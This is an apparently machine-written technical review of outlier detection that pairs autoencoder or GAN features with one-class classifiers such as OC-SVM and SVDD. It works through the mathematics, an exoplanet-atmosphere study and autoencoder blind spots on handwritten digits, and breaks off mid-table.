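# Autoencoder and GAN Features with One-Class Classifiers for Outlier Detection

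## How learned features are used to flag outliers

Outlier detection, also called anomaly detection, is the task of finding items that came from a different process than the rest of the data. Banks run it on card payments, network operators on traffic, and hospitals on brain scans. It differs from ordinary classification because examples of outliers are often scarce. An engineer who wants to catch failing gearboxes may have years of recordings from healthy ones but only a handful from broken ones, and the next failure may resemble none of those. The detector therefore learns only from normal (meaning ordinary) data. For each new item it computes an anomaly score, which should be higher the less the item resembles the training data.

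A one-class classifier is fitted only to normal items and then accepts or rejects new ones. Many detectors pair such a classifier with a neural network, usually an autoencoder or a generative adversarial network (GAN). The network first learns to represent each item by a short vector of features, called the latent code, and the classifier then draws a boundary around the codes of the normal items. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Pinon, Trombetta and Lartizien, 2025) describes this design as one of the two main families of current methods, the other being methods that score an item by how badly a network rebuilds it.

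### Why distances fail on raw data

Classical one-class classifiers rely on distances between items, and these distances become more similar as the number of measurements per item grows. This is a problem when the classifier is fitted to raw pixels or sensor readings instead of features learned by a network.

For points whose $d$ coordinates vary independently, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared distance is $d\sigma^2$ from a point to the mean and $2d\sigma^2$ between two points. The spread around these averages grows much more slowly with $d$. For Gaussian coordinates, the squared distance between two points has a standard deviation of $\sigma^2\sqrt{8d}$, so its relative spread is $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is 45% in ten dimensions and 2.6% in 3,072, the number of values in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image. *CFOF* (2019), which gives both expected squared distances, is about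 an outlier score designed to resist this fall in relative spread.

An anomaly that is off by $5\sigma$ in a single coordinate has its expected squared distance from any normal point raised by $25\sigma^2$. In ten dimensions, squared distances between normal points average $20\sigma^2$ with a standard deviation of about $9\sigma^2$, so the anomaly stands out. In 3,072 dimensions, the average is $6{,}144\sigma^2$ and the standard deviation is about $157\sigma^2$, which makes the same increase too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

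By contrast, an anomaly that is off by only $1\sigma$ in every coordinate gains $3{,}072\sigma^2$ in squared distance in 3,072 dimensions, almost twenty standard deviations. The harm therefore comes from measurements that are irrelevant to the anomaly, not from high dimension itself. *Theory of high-dimensional outliers* (2019) reaches the same conclusion in more general terms, finding that added dimensions expose an outlier that deviates along a large fraction of the relevant directions and hide one that deviates along few. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* points out that the classic theorem on the subject does not require the gap between the nearest and the farthest point to shrink to zero, only to grow more slowly than the distances themselves.

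Density estimates inherit the problem. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every training item and adds up the bumps at the new item $x$, so that a low sum means an anomaly. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) writes the resulting score as

$$o(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_j \exp\left(-\gamma\|x-x_j\|^2\right)$$

and works out what happens when all the squared distances lie close to their average. The exponentials become nearly linear, and the score reduces to the squared distance from the mean of the data plus a constant. Everything else about the shape of the data drops out. If the normal items form a ring, such a score rates an item in the empty middle as the most normal of all.

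High-dimensional data are easier to work with when their coordinates are far from independent, as they are in real data. An image of a handwritten digit may have 784 pixels, but slant, stroke width and a few other factors account for most of the variation. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) suggests that this low intrinsic dimension may be why nearest-neighbour methods still work on many high-dimensional datasets. It is also the reason to learn features before classifying. If normal items lie near a low-dimensional surface, a network that finds coordinates on that surface can give the classifier a few relevant numbers instead of thousands of mostly irrelevant ones.

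*Forte* (2024) warns that distances also concentrate in learned representations if these stay high-dimensional, and it reduces the representations to four scalar measures. *Exploring the Meaningfulness of Nearest Neighbor Search in High-Dimensional Space* (Chen, 2024) is more optimistic about learned embeddings and finds that the choice of distance function hardly matters. Both could well be right, since a representation with hundreds of coordinates may have only a few degrees of freedom.

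### Networks that supply the features

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder $E$ compresses an input $x$ to a code $z = E(x)$ with far fewer numbers, and the decoder $D$ rebuilds the input from the code. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of both networks to minimise the average reconstruction error over the $N$ normal items:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \|x_i - D(E(x_i))\|^2$$

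The code is too short to hold everything in the input, so training favors the information that most reduces the reconstruction error. For images, that means large or frequent variations in brightness. A faint mark that matters to a radiologist may contribute so little to that error that the code omits it.

The reconstruction error can serve as the anomaly score, on the assumption that a network trained on normal items will reconstruct anomalies badly. Pinon and colleagues note the common criticism that autoencoders often reconstruct anomalies too well. This is one reason to discard the decoder after training and judge items by their codes.

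A variational autoencoder's encoder outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over codes instead of a single code. A training penalty pulls these distributions towards a standard Gaussian, which tends to keep the space of codes smooth and free of gaps.

A GAN trains two networks against each other instead of learning to reconstruct its input. The generator turns random vectors into artificial items, and the discriminator classifies items as real or artificial. Training continues until the artificial items become hard to recognise. Features can come from the inner layers of the discriminator or from an extra encoder that maps items back to the generator's input vectors.

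### A hyperplane or a sphere

The one-class support vector machine (OC-SVM) comes from Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*. They wanted a small region that holds most of the data, which is an easier thing to find than the density at every point. Their method relies on a kernel, a function $k(z, z')$ that equals the dot product of two items after some mapping $\Phi$ into another space, so that nobody has to compute the mapping itself. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

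$$k(z,z') = \exp\left(-\gamma\|z-z'\|^2\right),$$

which is 1 for identical codes and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In the kernel's space the method looks for the hyperplane that separates the training codes $z_1,\dots,z_N$ from the origin with the largest margin:

$$\min_{w,\xi,\rho}\ \frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_i \xi_i - \rho \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,\Phi(z_i)\rangle \ge \rho - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0$$

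Here $w$ is the direction of the hyperplane and $\rho$ its offset. The slack $\xi_i$ measures how far code $i$ falls short of the boundary. The solution has the form

$$f(z) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, k(z_i,z) - \rho\Big),$$

where +1 means accept and −1 means reject. The weights $\alpha_i$ come from an equivalent problem, the dual:

$$\min_\alpha\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(z_i,z_j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\alpha_i\le\frac{1}{\nu N},\ \ \sum_i\alpha_i = 1$$

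Codes with positive weight are the support vectors, and the classifier needs to store only those.

Separating the data from the origin makes sense with a Gaussian kernel. Every code has length 1 in the kernel's space, because $k(z,z)=1$, and every pair of codes has a positive dot product. The codes therefore all lie on one side of the origin, and a hyperplane can always separate them from it. A new item whose code is far from all the training codes has kernel values near 0 with each of them, so it falls on the origin's side of the hyperplane. The classifier accepts an item whose code is close enough to enough of the training codes.

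The parameter $\nu$, between 0 and 1, limits the share of training codes that can fall outside the boundary. In the dual problem, the weights sum to 1 and none can exceed $1/(\nu N)$. Every code outside the boundary has this maximum weight, so at most $\nu N$ codes can be outside. At least $\nu N$ codes must have positive weight for the sum to reach 1, so $\nu$ is also a lower bound on the share of support vectors. In one toy problem of Schölkopf and colleagues, $\nu = 0.5$ left 43% of the points outside and made 54% support vectors; in another run, with $\nu = 0.1$, the figures were 3% and 24%. Under mild conditions, both shares converge to $\nu$ as the sample grows. As $\nu$ approaches 1, all the weights become equal and the OC-SVM becomes a kernel density estimate with a threshold.

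The kernel parameter $\gamma$ sets how close two codes must be to count as similar, with larger values requiring them to be closer. A small $\gamma$ gives one broad normal region, while a large one gives a separate region around each training code. When Schölkopf and colleagues reduced their kernel's scale parameter to a fifth of its value, the classifier treated a few stray points as part of the pattern, though it had largely ignored them before. Normal data alone cannot show which result is correct. Chalapathy, Menon and Chawla (2019), in *Anomaly Detection using One-Class Neural Networks*, chose $\gamma$ for their OC-SVM baseline from the values $2^{-10}$ to $2^{-1}$ by its performance on a tenth of the test samples, which requires labelled anomalies.

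Support vector data description (SVDD) replaces the hyperplane by a sphere with centre $a$ and radius $R$. Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, look for the smallest sphere around the data while allowing some points outside at a price $C$:

$$\min_{R,a,\xi}\ R^2 + C\sum_i\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\Phi(z_i)-a\|^2 \le R^2+\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0$$

A new item is an outlier if it falls outside the sphere. Only values of $C$ between $1/N$ and $1$ are useful, which is a narrower range than the formula suggests. Chang, Lee and Lin proved in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description* that below $C = 1/N$ the best radius is zero, so the classifier rejects everything except the exact centre. Above $C = 1$ the sphere has to contain every training point, and raising $C$ further changes nothing.

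For a Gaussian kernel the sphere and the hyperplane give the same classifier. The dual problem of SVDD is

$$\max_\alpha\ \sum_i\alpha_i\,k(z_i,z_i) - \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(z_i,z_j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\alpha_i\le C,\ \ \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

Because $k(z_i,z_i)=1$, the first sum equals 1 whatever the weights are. What remains is the OC-SVM's dual with $C = 1/(\nu N)$, so both methods arrive at the same weights. The scores agree as well. The centre of the sphere is $a = \sum_i\alpha_i\Phi(z_i)$, and the squared distance of a new code from it is

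$$\|\Phi(z)-a\|^2 = 1 - 2\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(z_i,z) + \text{const.},$$

which falls exactly as the OC-SVM's kernel sum rises. Geometrically, all codes lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and a plane and a ball can cut the same cap out of it. With a linear kernel $k(z,z)$ varies from item to item, and the two methods generally part ways.

Other one-class classifiers can fill the same role. A $k$-nearest-neighbour detector scores a code by its distance to the $k$-th closest training code. Kernel density estimation weights all training codes equally and flags codes where the estimated density is low. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen features and gives high scores to items that end up alone after few splits. *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (2024) found that correcting neighbour-based scores for local intrinsic dimension tended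 to improve on uncorrected scores in tests on 393 real datasets, especially where that dimension varied widely within a dataset.

### From training data to a score

A two-stage detector puts these parts together in a fixed order.

1. Train the autoencoder (or GAN) on normal items.
2. Freeze its weights. Nothing that follows changes the features.
3. Run every training item through the encoder and keep the codes.
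4. Scale the codes, for instance by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The Gaussian kernel adds up squared differences, so without this step a coordinate with a hundred times the range would drown out the others.
5. Fit the one-class classifier to the scaled codes.
6. Set a threshold. The OC-SVM supplies one in $\rho$; a user can also take a high quantile of the anomaly scores of normal items kept out of training.
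7. For each new item, compute the code, scale it with the stored means and deviations, compute the score and compare it with the threshold.

Training solves two separate optimisation problems. The first finds the network weights that minimise reconstruction error, without considering the boundary. The second keeps the features fixed and finds the $\alpha$ and $\rho$ that minimise the OC-SVM objective. Scoring requires no optimisation, only one pass through the encoder, a rescaling and one kernel evaluation per support vector. The decoder is needed only during training.

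Chalapathy and colleagues object, plausibly, that when the network is trained separately from the one-class classifier, the detection task has no influence on what the network learns. In jointly trained detectors, the one-class objective also shapes the features. As of 2025, however, Pinon and colleagues knew of no comprehensive study of how much joint training helps.

As a small example, suppose three normal items have the one-dimensional codes 1, 2 and 3, without scaling, and that $\gamma = 1$ and $\nu = 0.5$. Codes one unit apart have a kernel value of $e^{-1} = 0.368$, and codes two units apart have a value of $e^{-4} = 0.018$. Solving the dual gives weights of 0.409, 0.183 and 0.409, all below the cap of $1/(0.5\times 3) = 0.667$. The weighted kernel sum is 0.483 at each of the three training codes, so $\rho = 0.483$ and all three lie exactly on the boundary.

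Now a new item arrives with code 2.5. Its kernel values with the three training codes are 0.105, 0.779 and 0.779, and the weighted sum is

$$0.409\times 0.105 + 0.183\times 0.779 + 0.409\times 0.779 = 0.504$$

This exceeds $\rho$ by 0.020, so the classifier accepts the item. The table adds two more items and the corresponding figures for SVDD, whose squared radius in this example is 0.517.

| New code | Kernel sum | Sum minus $\rho$ | Squared distance from SVDD centre | Verdict |
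|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.504 | +0.020 | 0.476 | accept |
| 4 | 0.154 | −0.330 | 1.176 | reject |
| 10 | 0.000 | −0.483 | 1.483 | reject |

A code of 100 would get practically the same score as a code of 10. The kernel sum cannot fall below zero, so an OC-SVM with a Gaussian kernel hardly distinguishes a bad anomaly from a much worse one, whereas a nearest-neighbour distance keeps growing. The result also depends heavily on $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 10$, the three weights become almost equal and $\rho$ drops to 0.333, but the kernel sum at 2.5 drops to 0.055, so the classifier rejects an item halfway between two normal ones.

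Whether an item is flagged depends on the threshold, so researchers mostly compare detectors by the AUC, which doesn't require choosing one. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal items wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal item. For an OC-SVM, the anomaly score is $\rho$ minus the kernel sum, so a higher score means a more anomalous item. For example, if three normal test items score −0.02, 0.01 and 0.10, and two anomalies score 0.05 and 0.33, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores and doesn't account for how rare anomalies are, so a detector with a high AUC can still raise too many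 false alarms.

### Origins

Mary Moya of Sandia National Laboratories was using the idea of one-class classification some years before 1996, the date reference works usually give for the term. She worked on target recognition, where a network had to pick out one kind of vehicle and reject everything else. In *One-class generalization in second-order backpropagation networks for image classification*, she reported that a linear network could recognise new views of the vehicles it had trained on but could not reject other objects. *One-class classifier networks for target recognition applications*, a Sandia paper on radar images, attributed such failures to open decision boundaries. A boundary that only divides space in two leaves an unlimited region on the accepting side, where unfamiliar objects can fall.

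The two-stage design is nearly as old. In *Feature Discovery in Gray Level Imagery for One-Class Object Recognition*, Koch and Moya used a neural learning rule, the Generalized Hebbian Algorithm, to learn features, then passed them to a separate one-class classifier. The algorithm extracts principal components, and an autoencoder with only linear layers learns the same subspace.

The support vector methods developed separately, starting in 1963, when Vapnik and Lerner proposed characterising unlabelled data by a hyperplane that separates them from the origin. Their version allowed only linear boundaries in the input space and could not tolerate outliers. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest that these limits may have stalled the idea for more than three decades. Kernels later made nonlinear boundaries possible, and the parameter $\nu$ let the method tolerate outliers. At about the same time,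 *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors* (Tax and Duin, 1999) introduced a method that encloses the data in a sphere.

Schölkopf and colleagues tested their method on scanned handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, and most of the twenty digits it ranked as the worst outliers were odd or mislabelled. They had added ten input dimensions that recorded each digit's label, without which a well-written 3 labelled as an 8 would have looked like any other 3. A one-class classifier can find only outliers that differ in the features it receives, even when a network produces those features.

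Deep networks took over the first stage in the 2010s. Erfani, Rajasegarar and colleagues (2016), in *High-dimensional and large-scale anomaly detection using a linear one-class SVM*, trained a deep belief network, a stack of layers in which each learns to model the output of the one below, and fitted an OC-SVM to its features. The combination detected anomalies about as well as a deep autoencoder, but trained 3 times faster and tested 1,000 times faster. On the learned features, a linear kernel was no less accurate than nonlinear ones, and it reduces the sum over support vectors to a single dot product. A linear boundary is open, which the Sandia group had warned about, so this kind of detector depends on the network to keep anomalies off the accepting side.

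## Unusual planet atmospheres: an autoencoder followed by a one-class classifier

When a planet crosses in front of its star, gases in its atmosphere absorb some of the starlight, each at its own wavelengths. A transit spectrum records the fraction of light that the planet blocks at each wavelength. Astronomers usually infer an atmosphere's composition by fitting a physical model to this spectrum, which takes a lot of computing. The European Space Agency's planned Ariel telescope should observe about 1,000 planets, so a quick way to find the unusual ones would help.

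Roman, Panek and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning*, built a simple two-stage detector for unusual planet atmospheres, with an autoencoder followed by a one-class classifier. They also ran the same one-class classifiers on the raw spectra, which directly tests whether the autoencoder helps.

### Simulated spectra with one gas held back

The spectra come from a public database of 105,887 simulated Ariel observations. The atmospheres consist of hydrogen and helium with random amounts of water, methane, ammonia, carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide, and each spectrum has 52 wavelength bins. Roman and colleagues discarded spectra whose highest and lowest points differ by less than 210 parts per million (ppm) of the star's light. They also excluded planets under 1.5 Earth radii, which left 69,099 spectra.

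Carbon dioxide was the unknown gas. A spectrum counted as normal if carbon dioxide made up less than 0.01% of the five absorbing gases, and as anomalous if it made up more than 5%. The setup comes from *Searching for Novel Chemistry in Exoplanetary Atmospheres using Machine Learning* (Forestano, Matchev and colleagues, 2023), which reports 15,379 normal and 17,869 anomalous spectra. More than half of the 69,099 spectra therefore belong to neither class, so the test leaves out the borderline cases that a real survey would contain. However, the earlier study had treated each of four gases in turn as the unknown one, and Roman and colleagues kept only carbon dioxide because it had been the hardest to detect.

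They added independent Gaussian noise to every bin, with a standard deviation of 10, 20, 30 or 50 ppm. The median spectrum measures 630 ppm from top to bottom, so 50 ppm is about 8% of its height but almost a quarter of the height of the weakest spectra. They then shifted and scaled each spectrum separately so that its 52 values had mean 0 and variance 1. This removes most of the influence of the planet's and star's sizes and leaves the shape of the spectrum, which depends mainly on chemistry.

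The encoder passes the 52 values through layers of 64, 64 and 32 units to a code of 8 numbers, and the decoder reverses these steps. Roman and colleagues trained the network on normal spectra only. They then fitted three one-class classifiers to the normal data, once on raw spectra and once on codes:

- an OC-SVM with a Gaussian kernel, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\nu = 0.01$, which lets at most 1% of the training spectra fall outside the boundary;
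- k-means, which summarises the training data by ten cluster centres and scores an item by its distance to the nearest one;
- the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how densely training points surround an item with how densely they surround its 20 nearest neighbours.

The autoencoder's reconstruction error served as a further score. The table gives the AUCs, rounded to two decimals.

| Noise (ppm) | Reconstruction error | OC-SVM, raw | OC-SVM, codes | k-means, raw | k-means, codes | LOF, raw | LOF, codes |
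|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

At 10 ppm of noise, nearly every combination of classifier and features works. The differences between their scores grow with the noise, and each classifier does better on the autoencoder's codes than on raw spectra at every noise level. At 50 ppm, k-means puts 12% of the pairs of normal and anomalous spectra in the wrong order when it uses raw spectra, and 5% when it uses codes. The choice of classifier matters about as much as the choice of features, since k-means on raw spectra does as well at 50 ppm as the OC-SVM on codes.

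Roman and colleagues report a single AUC for each setting, without repeated runs or error bars. Forestano and colleagues tested on about 2,400 spectra of each kind. With a test set of that size, an AUC near 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.005 from the random choice of test spectra. The gaps at 50 ppm are at least ten times as large. We don't know how much the AUCs would change if the network started from different random weights, and the differences between the codes' scores at 10 ppm are too small to rank the codes.

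### Why the codes resist noise

The 52 bins vary together because a normal spectrum in this dataset depends mostly on the temperature and the amounts of four gases. A code of eight numbers is therefore more than large enough. Hayes, Kerins and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing exoplanet atmosphere retrieval using unsupervised machine-learning classification*, simulated spectra of 461 bins by varying five parameters and found that the first ten principal components explained 99.9% of the variance.

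*Unsupervised Machine Learning for Exploratory Data Analysis of Exoplanet Transmission Spectra* (2022) reports an even more extreme figure, with a single component holding 95.8% of the variance of simulated 13-bin spectra. But that component is almost exactly the average height of the spectrum, which Roman and colleagues subtract before training, so their scaled spectra probably compress less well than this figure suggests.

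Independent noise doesn't compress, because the noise in one bin carries no information about the noise in any other. Storing one bin's noise in the code would reduce the reconstruction error in only one of the 52 bins, whereas storing a change in temperature reduces it in many. Training therefore favours codes that combine many bins, which partly cancels the noise. For example, the average of nine equally noisy bins has a third of the noise of a single bin.

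To estimate the size of the effect, suppose a linear encoder projects each 52-bin spectrum onto eight perpendicular directions, and the noise in each bin has variance $\sigma^2$. In the raw spectrum, noise adds $52\sigma^2$ on average to the squared distance from a fixed point, with a standard deviation of $\sigma^2\sqrt{2\times 52} = 10.2\sigma^2$. After the projection, it adds $8\sigma^2$, with a standard deviation of $4\sigma^2$. The projection preserves differences between spectra along the eight directions, so an anomaly along them stands out about two and a half times as clearly against the noise. The projection would remove an anomaly that changes the spectrum only in other directions, but the AUCs show that carbon dioxide does change the codes.

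This also explains why the score for reconstruction error falls from almost 1 to 0.79. The decoder rebuilds a spectrum from only the eight directions, so the noise in the other 44 becomes part of the difference between input and output. At 10 ppm this noise is small, and a carbon dioxide feature that the decoder cannot rebuild accounts for most of the error. At 50 ppm the noise in a normal spectrum can produce an error just as large.

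K-means also benefits from having centres that contain almost no noise, because each of the ten is an average over many training spectra, more than a thousand if the clusters are of similar size. LOF compares a noisy spectrum with individual training spectra that are just as noisy. This is probably why k-means performs best on raw spectra at 20 ppm and above, and why LOF gains the most from the codes.

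Principal component analysis, which finds the best linear code, would remove independent noise in the same way without a neural network, but Roman and colleagues report no comparison with it. Hayes and colleagues ran k-means on ten principal components to sort spectra into classes, and the sorting remained reliable up to noise of about 10% of a spectrum's height. Roman and colleagues' noise level of 50 ppm is in the same range for a typical spectrum. The tasks differ, but the result makes it plausible that a linear code would have provided much of the benefit.

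### One kernel setting for two spaces

The OC-SVM had $\gamma = 0.2$ on raw spectra and on codes alike, and the same number doesn't mean the same kernel width in both. After scaling, every raw spectrum has squared length 52. The squared distance between two spectra then depends only on their correlation $r$:

$$\|x-x'\|^2 = 104\,(1-r), \qquad k(x,x') = e^{-20.8\,(1-r)}$$

If a spectrum's noise-free values have a standard deviation of 150 ppm across the bins, about a quarter of the median height, two observations of it with 10 ppm noise have a correlation of 0.996 and a kernel value of 0.91. With 50 ppm noise, the correlation drops to 0.90 and the kernel value to 0.12, so the classifier treats two observations of the same atmosphere as barely similar.

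A wider kernel, meaning a smaller gamma, would have tolerated the noise better. In scikit-learn's widely used *OneClassSVM*, the default gamma is 1/(number of features × their variance). For the scaled spectra, this is 1/52, or 0.019, which would give the two observations at 50 ppm a kernel value of 0.82. For codes of eight numbers with variance 1, it is 0.125. Compared with these defaults, 0.2 is about right for the codes but ten times too large for the raw spectra, so part of the OC-SVM's gain comes from tuning.

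Another rule of thumb leads to the opposite conclusion. *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection* (Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues, 2017) derives the kernel width from the average squared distance between training points, without using any anomalies. For 13,000 training items, about as many as Forestano and colleagues used, the formula gives a $\gamma$ of at least 0.175 for the raw spectra and 1.14 for eight codes with variance 1. By this rule, a $\gamma$ of 0.2 suits the raw spectra but is too small for the codes, so the experiment understates what the codes can do.

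Both rules give a larger $\gamma$ for such codes than for the spectra, but they don't show whether the shared value suited the codes or the spectra better. The actual variance of the codes is also unknown. Training doesn't fix it, because the decoder can undo any stretching by the encoder, and Roman and colleagues do not mention rescaling the codes before fitting the classifiers.

The earlier study gives weak evidence that the OC-SVM kernel in the 2026 study may have been too narrow. Forestano and colleagues also used $\gamma = 0.2$ on raw spectra when carbon dioxide was the unknown gas, but their printed formula scales each spectrum to squared length 1. This gives a kernel of $e^{-0.4(1-r)}$, which is far wider than the one in the 2026 study. Their OC-SVM separated the two classes almost perfectly at 10 ppm, and noise reduced its performance less than LOF's. In the 2026 study, the OC-SVM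 on raw spectra reached an AUC of only 0.97 at 10 ppm, behind LOF. But Forestano and colleagues also write that the scaling gives unit standard deviation, which contradicts their formula and would make the two kernels the same. They also show their AUCs only in plots and ran LOF with 10 neighbours instead of 20.

K-means and LOF give better evidence of the codes' value because neither has a kernel width, so multiplying all the codes by ten would not change their outlier rankings. At 50 ppm, using codes instead of raw spectra raises their AUCs by 0.07 and 0.26 respectively, compared with 0.05 for the OC-SVM. The codes therefore do help in this experiment, and only the size of the gain for the OC-SVM is uncertain. Tuning $\gamma$ separately for spectra and codes would settle this, and in larger benchmarks such tuning can change which detector performs best.

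### A well-marked anomaly

Carbon dioxide leaves a clear mark between 4 and 5 micrometres in the scaled spectra, so an astronomer could find it just by measuring those bins. The detector is meant for gases that nobody thought to look for, and a test on one known gas is weak evidence of how well it would find them.

The results on raw spectra already vary from gas to gas. Forestano and colleagues found that LOF stayed close to perfect when methane was the unknown gas, but deteriorated faster with noise for ammonia, water and carbon dioxide. They set $\gamma$ to 0.02 for methane and 0.2 for the other three without giving a rule for the choice, and they checked LOF's number of neighbours against known anomalies, which a survey team looking for an unknown gas would not have. In the 2025 conference abstract *Detecting unusual chemical signatures using autoencoder-based anomaly detection*, Panek,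 Roman and colleagues planned to add atmospheres in chemical equilibrium as another kind of anomaly, but the 2026 study tests only carbon dioxide.

The simulated noise is also easier to remove than much of what a telescope records. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that real observations may include clouds, hazes, contamination from the star and instrumental errors. Some of these distort neighbouring bins together, so an encoder cannot average them out as it does independent noise, and may encode them as if they were chemistry. Noise levels will also differ from planet to planet, whereas Forestano and colleagues always trained and tested at the same level. A detector trained on clean spectra could flag a planet just because its star is faint.

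Related work on light curves, which record a star's brightness over time, suggests that outlier detection depends on what the code describes. In *Automatically detecting anomalous exoplanet transits*, Hönes and Miller used a pair of variational autoencoders to represent both the main dip in brightness and the small deviations left over. On two artificial datasets, their codes for the deviations suited outlier detection much better than either the raw data or the codes of an ordinary variational autoencoder. The ordinary autoencoder probably did worse because its single short code mostly describes the dip, the largest variation in the data.

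## Handwritten digits: what reconstruction error and latent codes each miss

In the planet experiment, latent codes gave better outlier scores than the reconstruction error because they filtered out noise. Codes aren't always better, though, because the two methods miss different anomalies. Handwritten digits are convenient for studying what each one misses, since anyone can see whether an image shows a digit. Researchers mostly use MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits, and treat some digits as normal data and the rest as anomalies.

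### Perfect reconstruction far from the data

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that an autoencoder can rebuild an item perfectly however far it lies from the training data. Their proof covers linear autoencoders, which have no nonlinear units. If the data have mean zero, the best linear autoencoder with a code of $d$ numbers projects each input onto the subspace of the first $d$ principal components. Let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span this subspace, so that $V^\top V = I$. The encoder may mix and stretch the code by any invertible matrix $C$, but the decoder undoes this:

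$$z = C V^\top x, \qquad \hat{x} = V C^{-1} z = V V^\top x$$

Now take any point $a = Vc$ in the subspace. Its reconstruction is $VV^\top Vc = Vc = a$, so its error is exactly zero, whatever the length of $c$. Projecting a vector onto the subspace never lengthens it, so for every training item $x_i$

$$\|a - x_i\| \ge \|c - V^\top x_i\| \ge \|c\| - \|V^\top x_i\|.$$

A long enough $c$ therefore puts $a$ arbitrarily far from all the training data. Training determines the subspace, but the reconstruction error does not indicate which part of it the data occupy.

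Most autoencoders are nonlinear, usually because their units are ReLUs, which output $\max(0,u)$ for an input $u$. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, with one linear map (plus a constant) for each combination of active units. Along a straight path away from the data, units switch on or off only a finite number of times, so the network eventually applies a single map. If that map reproduces its inputs along the path, the reconstruction error stays low at any distance.

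Bouman and Heskes give a simple example of this. Suppose all normal points lie on the diagonal of a plane, and the encoder is a single ReLU unit with a bias large enough to keep it active for all of them. The network is then linear on the data and can reconstruct every point perfectly. The unit also stays active for all points farther up the diagonal, so the network reconstructs them perfectly too, no matter how far they are from the data. Far enough down the diagonal, the unit switches off, and the network gives the same output for every input beyond that point.

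For less tidy data they have experiments and an intuition, but no proof. They trained a small ReLU autoencoder with a one-number code on 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian. They found a region well outside the data where the error was lower than in much of the area the normal points occupied. In the opposite direction the encoder and decoder no longer matched exactly, but the error was still low enough to be a problem. Networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, stopped reconstructing points beyond the ends of a single cluster. But with two clusters, the networks reconstructed points in a strip between the clusters better than many normal points.

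Ordinary training allows all this because it only minimizes error on normal items. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) argues that an autoencoder should learn the distribution of the normal data, so that the error rises wherever normal items become less probable.

### An image that is not a digit

To look for such failures in images, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of codes into images, passed each image through the network and measured its reconstruction error. At the code (−4.2, −5.2), outside the region of normal codes, the decoder produced an image that shares some strokes with the training digits but resembles none of them. The network reconstructed this image with an error of 0.014. The lowest error for any normal digit was 8.47, so no threshold on the error could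 reject the image without also rejecting every training digit.

A network trained on 0 and 1 failed in a different place, where the codes of the two digits meet. There the decoder produced a blend of the two, which the network rebuilt with an error of 0.022, far below the lowest error for a normal digit, 1.61. The network also had low errors at the edge of the 1s, but there the decoder drew a slanted 1, which is uncommon but legitimate. Users want a network to reconstruct some inputs beyond its training data, such as this one.

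These errors are presumably summed over the pixels, because a mean squared error cannot exceed 1 when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Over 784 pixels, that works out to a typical error per pixel of 0.10 for the best-reconstructed 4, 5 or 7 and 0.004 for the non-digit.

The comparison somewhat favors the constructed image, because the decoder generated it and so can draw it, whereas a scanned digit has details that two numbers cannot encode. A smoothed 4 from the same decoder would probably also have a much lower error than any scanned 4. The experiment proves that blind spots exist and that an attacker could find them, but it doesn't show how often ordinary anomalies go undetected because of them. When other researchers reproduced the network and used real images of the remaining digits as anomalies, it reached an AUC of 0.866, so most of these anomalies had higher errors than most normal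 digits.

Bouman and Heskes could easily find failures only with some choices of normal digits and some random seeds. In some runs, a region of false reconstruction vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. A user with only normal data cannot tell from the training error whether their network has these failures. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for badly handled inputs before relying on a detector. A grid search is enough for two-number codes, and they suggest gradient-based search for longer ones.

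### The opposite blind spot

A one-class classifier on the codes would probably reject the image at (−4.2, −5.2), because its code lies away from the normal ones. But such a classifier can also miss outliers. Suppose the normal data are the points $t(1,1)$ with $t$ between −1 and 1. An autoencoder can reconstruct them perfectly by encoding each point as the average of its two coordinates and decoding a code $t$ as $(t,t)$. One detector accepts codes between −1 and 1, and another accepts squared errors up to 0.1.

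| Input | Code | Squared error | Verdict from code | Verdict from error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.02 | accept | accept |
| (10, 10) | 10 | 0 | reject | accept |
| (3, −3) | 0 | 18 | accept | reject |

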